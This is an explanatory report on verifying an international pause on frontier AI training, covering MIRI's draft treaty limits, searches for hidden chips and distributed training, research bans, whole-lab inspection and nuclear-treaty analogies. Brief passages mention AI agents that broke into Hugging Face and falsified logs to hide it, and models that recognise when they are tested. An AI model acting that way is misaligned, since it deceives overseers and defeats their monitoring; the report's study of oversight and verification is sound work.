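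A simpler rule would be to stop making AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft mentions this as a fallback if governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. Inspectors would still have to visit factories, since the same plants make chips for phones and laptops, but would not have to judge whether an AI chip could be adapted for training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly includes inspections to check that factories make only authorised designs. The hardwired pause would be more attractive to the countries that would have to sign it, because it would let AI use keep growing. It would also let both sides expand the inference capacity that their armed forces and cyber agencies use.

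Scientists train models for work such as weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes, and they would still need somewhere to do it. Mint describes "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent projects. A preserve with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 1,000 days to complete a run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so its small size alone would give some protection at first. As algorithms improved, its managers would have to reduce the number of chips or examine the projects more closely. Checking projects would still be easier than at a commercial data centre, because researchers who accepted a place in the preserve would have agreed to show their work.

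## Finding undeclared chips and forbidden research under the MIRI draft agreement

Monitoring inside declared data centres covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so a government could accept all of it and still train a new model elsewhere. One of the most detailed plans for preventing this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian research organisation. Its staff expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. The draft treaty would halt progress until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

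### What the draft would limit

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, where every decision would need both countries' votes. A technical body would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the training limits, which are far below the size of today's frontier runs.

| Limit | What applies above it | Time to reach it with 16 H100s | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
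|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run and its code | 7.3 days | $5,600 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training, including any further training of older models | 73 days | $56,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | $560,000 |

The times assume, as MIRI does, low-precision arithmetic, which makes an H100 about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. The run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in those examples is 350 times the highest limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of each FLOP. Other proposals would set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

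Any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into bigger facilities and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

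The exemption for small clusters could allow dangerous post-training. A cluster of 16 chips, which would not have to be declared, would take two years to train a new model past 10^24 FLOP but could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in 73 days. A run of that size is small by the standards of frontier reinforcement learning, but it might be enough to add one dangerous skill to an existing capable model.

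MIRI also wants chips in fewer places so that other states could disable them if a government broke the agreement. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes against facilities working towards superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. These terms make the threat of punishment more credible than it was in the Iran deal. But, as in Iran, declaring a site could help a rival attack it, and the draft would give the rival a legal argument for the attack. A government might therefore be tempted to leave some sites undeclared.

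### Searching for what nobody declared

Under the draft, each government would start by looking for unreported chips in its own country. It could require owners to report them, compare the reports with the sales records of chip and server companies, and interview the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors could make spot checks on the records. This should work well against a company or university that ignored the rules. But if the government was hiding the chips, it would control most of the people searching for them. MIRI concedes that having each country consolidate its own chips might then give other states too little assurance.

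The rival would have to rely on its own intelligence gathering. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked how small a hidden site would have to be to escape the proposed detection methods. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for such agreements, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of detection.

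Whether an undeclared site can be found depends largely on how the building gets rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It could fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with one stands out in a satellite image. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

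| H100-equivalents | What a satellite might see | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge, usually well-known data centre | 7 hours | 100 days |
| 10,000 | Unusually heavy cooling for the size of the building | 3 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 27 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 274 years |

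(The times use the earlier speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip.)

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies with better images and more analysts may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the test sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state seriously tried to hide a site, nobody could rule out a secret one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

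Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The country checking for violations would also need records from the electricity company, which would probably be under the suspected government's authority.

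Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellites for finding small sites. The draft offers them anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. It leaves out payment because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to betray them. However, a small secret project would employ fewer people who could report it, and they could be carefully chosen.

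If a tip or an image raised suspicion, a party could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could watch the building and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year, the number the Americans first asked for in the test-ban talks. If a country had 5,000 buildings that could contain a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have only a 0.4% chance of including the right one.

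A more serious problem is that both members of the Executive Council must approve each inspection, so China could veto a visit to a Chinese site and the United States a visit to an American one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this article, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no state has ever requested one. MIRI's draft also lets sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, admit foreigners less often and rely more on automatic monitoring. A treaty may be impossible without these concessions, but a rival would worry most about the sensitive facilities.

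### Accounting for twenty million chips

An accountant could approach the problem from the other direction, by working out how many chips should exist and subtracting those that inspectors have found:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips counted at declared sites − chips known to be destroyed.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave something like a million. Finding out where a chip is located is harder than finding out who owns it. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, although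 it looked only for large buildings and used only public sources.

Suppose a full inventory did much better and accounted for 99% of the chips. If each chip is roughly equal to an H100, the missing 1% is

0.01 × 20.2 million = 202,000 chips,

and 202,000 chips could complete the run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days. With an error of 0.1%, the missing 20,200 chips would need 495 days, which is still within a two-year pause. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to account for the world's stock to within 0.05%. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency expects measurements at a uranium enrichment plant to be accurate to about 0.2%. Chips should be easier to count than uranium is to measure, but enrichment plants have kept accounts for inspectors from the start.

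A gap in the accounts does not prove that anyone is cheating. Chips fail, and before an agreement their owners have no reason to record how they dispose of them. If 3% of all chips had been scrapped without paperwork, investigators could not account for 600,000 chips even if every government was honest. And 202,000 missing chips scattered among thousands of owners would be much less dangerous than the same number in one government's hands. The accounts can't show whether missing chips were scrapped, scattered among many owners or held by one government, so they are better at setting an upper limit on hidden compute than at finding it.

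Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because it moves chips away from their recorded locations. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is only 0.7% of the current stock, but 140,000 H100-equivalents in one place could complete the same run in 71 days. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but their owners might hesitate to declare them because they would have to admit how they got them. An amnesty might therefore improve the inventory more than extra inspectors would.

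New chips are a smaller problem, because the draft would have inspectors follow each one from the factory to a declared site, and production is concentrated enough to make this feasible. If the tracking worked, the stock of hidden chips could not grow, so governments would need to search for it thoroughly only once.

### Training spread over many small sites

A government could also avoid having a large secret site by dividing a training run among many clusters, each too small to require registration. The draft banned this from the beginning, but each cluster on its own would have looked legal to an inspector.

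MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. A MIRI staff member reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator of many small sites training one model over the internet. The simulator estimates how much efficiency the run would lose to slow connections under different arrangements, and how good the finished model would be. These estimates are extrapolated from existing experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

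The work led MIRI to add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. The original rule counted only speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 but can have the same 80 gigabytes. Under the old rule, a site could have held 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, without registering, but the new limit allows only 16. Training software commonly uses 16 bytes per weight, so the largest model that fits into an unregistered site shrinks from 250 billion weights to 80 billion. A larger model would have to be split between sites, and training it would depend much more on the slow connections between them.

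According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. The extra cost would probably not deter a state that already wanted to spend billions. The number of sites matters more, because each one needs power, maintenance and somebody to visit it. MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites in total. If the chance that someone reports a given site is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of at least one report in a year is 33% with 4,000 sites (1 − 0.9999^4,000) and 86% with 20,000.

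Inspectors would then have to use the reported site to find the others. A technician who looked after a few racks might not know what they were part of, and the owner could claim they were an ordinary small cluster. Evidence of regular traffic with other sites would be important, and MIRI thinks inspections might find it even if the operators tried to disguise it. MIRI considers such an operation "highly unlikely" to stay hidden. That seems plausible for a frontier-scale run, but MIRI announced these results before publishing the full study, so outsiders could not yet check the simulator.

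The conclusion does not hold for every run the draft forbids. Training a model with just over 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290 chips, or 18 clusters of the largest unregistered size. Slow connections between clusters would increase the number of clusters needed, perhaps several times over, but it would still be far below the tens of thousands of sites that MIRI's confidence depends on.

### Why a fixed limit loosens every year

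As algorithms improve, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models each year. An Epoch AI study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. MIRI uses the central estimate of 3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about 4 times a year.

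Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, gave a much higher figure in a tentative analysis in December 2025. He suggested that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. Such estimates also include gains from better training data.

| Yearly gain | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what 3.5 × 10^26 does today | Chips needed in three years to match 10,000 today |
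|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 10 years | 1,700 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 years | 370 |
| 5.3-fold | 3.5 years | 67 |
| 60-fold | 17 months | Less than one |

The last entry is implausible, which suggests that a 60-fold rate could not continue for three years. But even at the central estimate, a project that would now need a building with conspicuous cooling could, within three years, fit in one that looks like a supermarket. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, by itself reduced the compute required about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments might have little warning of a similar discovery during a pause.

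However, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depended on the scale of training. Estimates based on large runs may therefore overstate what someone with a small hidden cluster could gain.

The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. This would keep the rules up to date, but it wouldn't help anyone find the smaller clusters that the new rules covered. Lowering the registration limit far enough would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. MIRI therefore proposes slowing the decay by banning the research that causes it.

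### Checking that research has stopped

The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, could continue.

Research is harder to detect than a large training run because it can require very little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft would let anyone own without registering. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

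Three circumstances help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers eventually need more chips. Few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. And most researchers would obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

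His paper lists 28 measures. Much of the checking could be automatic at organisations such as OpenAI, which would still be running existing models. Staff would register their research plans in advance, and an AI reviewer would read their code. The reviewer would report to inspectors only whether the code contained a forbidden method, such as a new training algorithm, in order to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

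Inspectors would also examine the code for every sizeable training run on declared chips and reject any run that used an unfamiliar method. Scher considers this especially valuable because a secret team that discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips could not use it in a large declared data centre without exposing itself. Inspectors could also test new models for abilities that known methods don't explain. These tests give only a reason to investigate, because nobody can predict a model's abilities accurately from its training and some models recognise when they are being tested.

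Finding secret projects requires older methods, such as interviews, search warrants, informers and sting operations. Scher would reward whistleblowers, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests lie detectors. Scientists have not shown that they work reliably, but a weak signal could at least help investigators decide where to look next.

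Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse as models learn to do research. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, and experts can be interviewed, followed or persuaded to talk. Once models can do the experts' work, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding covert projects, but once models replace the experts, far fewer people will be able to blow the whistle or provide intelligence. Inspectors could monitor models on declared chips, which raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, but they would miss models on hidden chips. Scher is uncertain how easily governments could verify a research ban.

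He also warns that officials could abuse these powers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. A list of researchers and their jobs, interviews and private projects would be useful to a secret police force. The risk of abuse might also make the evidence less reliable, since researchers who feared the authorities would be less likely to speak openly to inspectors.

### How much hidden training the system could miss

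MIRI believes its agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but less likely to be so if they delayed. Koopmanschap and Barten are similarly confident about declared sites and new chips, partly because inspectors could always fall back on cutting the power or stopping production. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so it may be too optimistic about verification between rivals, which matters most here.

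These positions differ less than they seem to, because the draft has a wide safety margin. Its limit is 10^24 FLOP, but a hidden site just small enough to escape satellite detection, with about 10,000 chips, could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A government could therefore exceed the limit a hundredfold with little risk of detection by satellite. This might be tolerable at the start of a pause, because the resulting model would be trained with about a third of the compute in the frontier-sized example, and both countries would presumably already have models at least as good.

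If research continued at its recent pace, a 3-fold gain each year, the margin would disappear in about 11 months, when the same hidden site could match the frontier-sized run. A year later, its model would be well ahead of anything the honest side was allowed to train. If the research ban instead cut effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, to about 12% a year, the margin would last about nine years. The true figure is probably lower, because a cheat could start from an existing model and because useful ideas might not fall in proportion to the number of researchers. How long a rival could trust the training limit therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is harder to check than the limit.

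## Putting a rival's inspectors inside AI laboratories

Satellite images and chip records reveal little about what researchers are working on. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, therefore call for "whole-lab inspection" in a proposal that AI Frontiers published in August 2026. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access to offices and data centres and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security, but they could not start, stop or change anything.

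A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Choussat and Khoja think governments could begin without new tools. They accept that today's devices for checking chips without exposing secrets would not withstand a hostile state, so they propose letting inspectors see the secrets.

### What people inside could check

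Inspectors would mainly help in judging the purpose of training. A chip log can show that someone post-trained a model, but an inspector who can read the training data can also see whether it taught the model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better programs. Choussat and Khoja would allow training that makes a model safer as long as its general abilities, which inspectors would test before and after, do not rise much. Somebody would have to decide how large a rise to allow. Test scores also depend on the software around a model, as Astra's two results on the same puzzles showed, so inspectors would have to use the same software both times.

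AI-led research is even harder to detect by monitoring chips, because most of it is inference, but it would be fairly obvious in the work logs. Inspectors could enforce limits on how long models work unsupervised and how much compute a company uses to run them for its own purposes. They could also enforce a rule that only people may start training runs.

Suppose the records show that 8,000 chips spent nine days on a job labelled "evaluation". At the speed used in earlier examples, that is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a lot for a test. An inspector might proceed like this:

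1. Look up who started the job, which code it ran and which files it wrote. An evaluation mostly writes text and scores. Training a model with a trillion weights usually produces checkpoints of up to 16 terabytes each, so the storage records might settle the matter within an hour.
2. Have the company compute a hash of the model's weights before and after the job. If the two match, the job did not change that model.
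3. If they differ, read the code and a sample of the training data to find out which abilities the job was meant to improve.
4. Read the messages from the days around the launch, then separately interview the engineer who started the job and a colleague from another team.
5. Visit the data centre to confirm that the chips in the log are there and that the power readings fit the job.
6. Ask the company to repeat a short stretch of the job while the inspector watches.

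Choussat and Khoja do not say who would rule on the case if the company's explanation remained doubtful.

Inspectors could not do this for every job, so the proposal would have them start with the jobs that use the most compute and let AI agents search the rest of the records. They would also have to group jobs that used the same weights, or a company could divide a large run into pieces too small to attract attention. It is unclear whose agents would search the records. The company's own agents would be checking on the company that owns them, but few companies would give a rival country's agents access to their files.

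### Whether the proposal's assumptions hold

Choussat and Khoja assume companies already record most of what inspectors need. They say most AI companies log employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and constantly save records of experiments. The claim about experiment records is easy to believe, since a laboratory that cannot reconstruct its experiments wastes a great deal of money.

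A rival might not be able to rely on the records, because they could be falsified. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A manager with full control of the computers could falsify them more thoroughly. The companies could send a copy of every entry to storage that neither country could alter alone, but they would then lose control over a large archive of their secrets.

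Companies also have little practice in handing over such records. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries do not currently supply even the information an AI incident hotline would need. No American federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents. Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory during development.

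Their second assumption is that inspectors would make little difference because trade secrets already leak to rival states through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. The estimates in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* allow a rough test of this. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

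So a lot does reach China, but it closes only about half of the gap. It comes largely from answers that American companies sell to customers, whereas inspectors would read code and private messages. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold up, American companies have more to lose from inspection than Choussat and Khoja suppose. Inspection could also compromise the companies' security. The proposal does not list model weights among the things inspectors may read, but anyone who reads a company's code and messages will learn how it guards them.

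ChinaTalk uses the same evidence to argue that the United States could slow down alone. If Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones, an American slowdown would leave them less to follow. Washington would then not need to inspect China, but this approach would give Beijing no way to check what the Americans were doing.

Finally, Choussat and Khoja expect large hidden projects to show up in chip makers' records, with satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. This is the weakest of the three assumptions. Even an inventory that traced 99% of the world's frontier chips would leave about 200,000 untraced. The records are also least reliable for the chips an American would most want to check, because Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers would be reporting on chips they made at home.

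Inspectors inside the companies would improve the search in one way, because they could see who worked there. If forty of a company's best engineers left for an unnamed institute in the same month, inspectors would have good reason to ask about it. But an agreement that covered only companies would not give the inspectors access to the institute.

### How more access can produce more doubt

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues against the whole-lab proposal in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which War on the Rocks published two weeks after the proposal appeared. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and argues that in AI, improving one can worsen the other.

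He means records of chip use, which reveal much less than messages and code. Even these could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how quickly a country can gather its computing power and how often its chips break down. A rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, or store them and analyse them again years later with better models. The host therefore has to guess what the rival will be able to infer with future software.

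An invented example shows how the difficulties make each other worse. A company reports its total chip use every day, and inspectors can estimate the true total to within 10%. If the company secretly trains a model on 20% of its chips for ten days, the daily figures are off by 20% and the inspectors notice. But daily figures also reveal the daily pattern of the company's permitted work, so it insists on monthly reports. The secret run then adds only 6.7% to the month's total (20% × 10/30), which is within the margin of error. Better analysis might reduce the margin to 5% and expose the run again, but inspectors would also learn more about the company from each monthly report, so the company would want to report even less.

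Domestic politics can also drive the cycle. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, who found in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence limits what counts as adequate verification but does not decide it. Opponents of a test ban could point to explosions muffled in caves and call any remaining risk unacceptable, and opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with each new way of hiding a training run. Satisfying them would require giving inspectors more access, which would revive the host's fear of spying.

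Daley has no measurements to show how strong this cycle would be, and better monitoring does not always set it off. Seismometers improved enormously after 1963 but still revealed little besides earthquakes and explosions. Whether monitoring sets off the cycle depends on whether engineers can separate proof of compliance from everything else in the data, which Daley calls filterability. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce the leakage of other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that doing this for a whole agreement, against a state that is trying to learn more, remains conjecture. His objection applies especially strongly to whole-lab inspection, which does little to filter what inspectors see.

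### Advance warning of large training runs

Daley considers a more modest bargain. Each country could train whatever it liked, but would have to declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical office would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and request a visit if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

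This gives the other side time to respond. If a run takes 100 days and the rules require 30 days' notice, the other side knows about the new model 130 days before it exists. If a country breaks the rule and inspectors discover the run halfway through, they still have 50 days. If they discover it only after the model is finished and copied, they have had no warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

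Two rivals might accept this if both expected to keep developing AI and neither thought a small lead would become permanent. A country that believed its lead could be decisive would have little reason to give notice, and Daley admits that it might refuse. He also acknowledges that using more compute at inference can give models new abilities without a new training run.

His scheme would not verify a pause, since it permits anything that has been declared. It could still help when a pause ends. In 1961 the Soviet Union gave about two days' notice before it resumed nuclear tests. If a pause required months of notice before anyone restarted training, leaving it openly would be less dangerous, and an undeclared run would break the rules whatever excuse the government gave.

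### Military work that the host will not show

During a training pause, laboratories could continue military and cyber-defence work with existing models, and some do a good deal of it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) lists partnerships between OpenAI and Anduril, which makes military drones, between Microsoft and Palantir, and between Meta and Lockheed Martin. No government would let a rival's inspectors read what its officers were asking these models.

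Cyber defence would cause the most trouble, because it can look much like forbidden training. To find flaws in a program, thousands of copies of a model try to break into it, and another program records which attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning also runs and scores many attempts, but then uses the scores to change the model's weights. An inspector who investigated the job in the usual way would see the list of flaws, perhaps weeks before anyone had repaired them, and could pass it to hackers at home.

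The easy solution is to exempt secret work, but the agreement would then need a national limit on exempt chips. A laboratory that set aside 10,000 of its 100,000 chips could use them to post-train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If ten laboratories each set aside that many and their government could link the exempt chips, it would have enough to complete a frontier training run in 100 days.

Governments could instead treat every refusal of access as suspicious and punish it, as they have with uranium enrichment. That works when honest hosts rarely refuse. Suppose one host in ten is cheating and cheats always refuse. If 5% of honest hosts refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a host is cheating from 10% to 69%. If 60% of honest hosts refuse because they have military contracts, a refusal raises that chance to only 16%.

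### Covers, gates and locked computers

Choussat and Khoja argue that if Russians and Americans could walk into each other's bases and count warheads for more than two decades, inspectors can surely check work logs. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) call the inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty extremely intrusive, and think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. But the nuclear treaties carefully limited what inspectors could see.

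| Agreement | Inspections | What the host could hide |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, inspections 1988–2001 | 20 short-notice visits a year at first, later 15 and then 10, plus up to 30 resident inspectors at one factory on each side | Anything too small to contain a banned missile; the design of permitted missiles |
| START, in force 1994–2009 | Up to 15 visits a year to check declared numbers and 10 to count warheads, plus other types | The warheads' shape, under covers that still allowed counting |
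| New START, in force 2011–2026 | Up to 18 a year; 328 in all, none after March 2020 | The same |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | About 240 a year at chemical plants before the pandemic; no challenge inspections | Under managed access, papers, equipment, computer screens and some rooms |

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, whose first stage looked the same from outside, so inspectors had to tell the two apart. American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk factory could measure any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile, X-ray part of a missile in its canister, and have up to eight canisters a year opened. At missile bases they used neutron detectors, because the three warheads on an SS-20 gave off a different pattern from the single warhead on an SS-25. The readings revealed little about how the warheads worked. Even so, the arrangement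 was delicate. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent missiles out without letting the Americans scan them, because the two governments were still arguing about how to use the X-ray machine.

Managed access is the Chemical Weapons Convention's method for challenge inspections at sensitive sites. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern about its compliance in another way. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country to enter the site. That delay may be acceptable for nerve agents, which leave traces, but it would give an AI laboratory plenty of time to delete files.

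The comparison with warheads makes whole-lab inspection look more workable than it is. Inspectors who counted covered warheads learned only how many there were, while inspectors who read a laboratory's code would learn how it builds its models. Chemical weapons inspectors allow a host to switch off its computers, but AI inspectors would need to see what those computers contain.

The gate at Votkinsk is a more useful model for military work. A laboratory could move its secret projects to a separate hall, and American agencies already keep much of their classified computing on separate networks. Inspectors would count the chips as they went in, check the hash of each model against the list of permitted ones, and confirm that no fast connection linked the hall to other chips. They would never read the prompts or the models' answers. To be sure that nobody retrained a model inside, they would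 need chips that could prove the model's weights had not changed, and such chips are not yet secure against tampering by their owner. Until they are, the hall would have to be small enough to slow any secret training. With 2,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 145 days. But a small hall would also limit the military work that the pledge was supposed to permit, so a defence ministry might reject it.

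### What Chinese and American experts might accept

Neither government appears to have responded to the whole-lab proposal. Chinese officials have been openly suspicious of American technology for monitoring chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or remote off-switches. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the authorities have since told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance.

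This distrust is a reason to use human inspectors, since Chinese officials can watch what a visitor does more easily than they can examine an American chip. Chinese experts also doubt American motives. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes several who see the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of AI companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Sputnik, *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China*, 2026). Inspectors in American laboratories could check whether this is true of the companies there.

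Liu Chong works at an institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, he thinks China and the United States should agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy and on when rising risk should lead them to slow or stop training. But he says they need not share core technology or model parameters. Letting inspectors read a company's code would almost certainly go beyond what he proposes. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* suggests narrower access, in which countries would let others test only the models and data most likely to pose a security risk. It notes that New START also opened only part of each arsenal. Such limited access would not be enough to verify a pause, because the host would choose what to show.

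American officials praise openness but have offered little of it. Bessent has said that moving from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers is very important. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that the dialogue he helped set up has no means of verification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations allow, according to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that even the incident channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) goes further and argues that counting and capping cannot work for a general-purpose technology.

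If the politics changed, Washington would also have to find inspectors who understood reinforcement learning and could read Chinese. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at $15 million. At $300,000 per inspector, including travel and support, the whole budget would pay for 50.

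## Plan A and the shrinking time to respond during a long pause

A pause that lasts for years has to withstand changes that would not matter over a few weeks. Factories keep making chips, and either side could use its growing stock for forbidden training. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, follows such a pause year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if they follow the plan.

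### A deal in 2029 and a pause from 2035

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Both declare their chips and stop all new training for a while, probably by restricting the chips to inference, according to *Executive summary*, a guide to the plan on Substack. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. They pause training again in 2035, when models are about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During those five years, researchers use huge numbers of these models to work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

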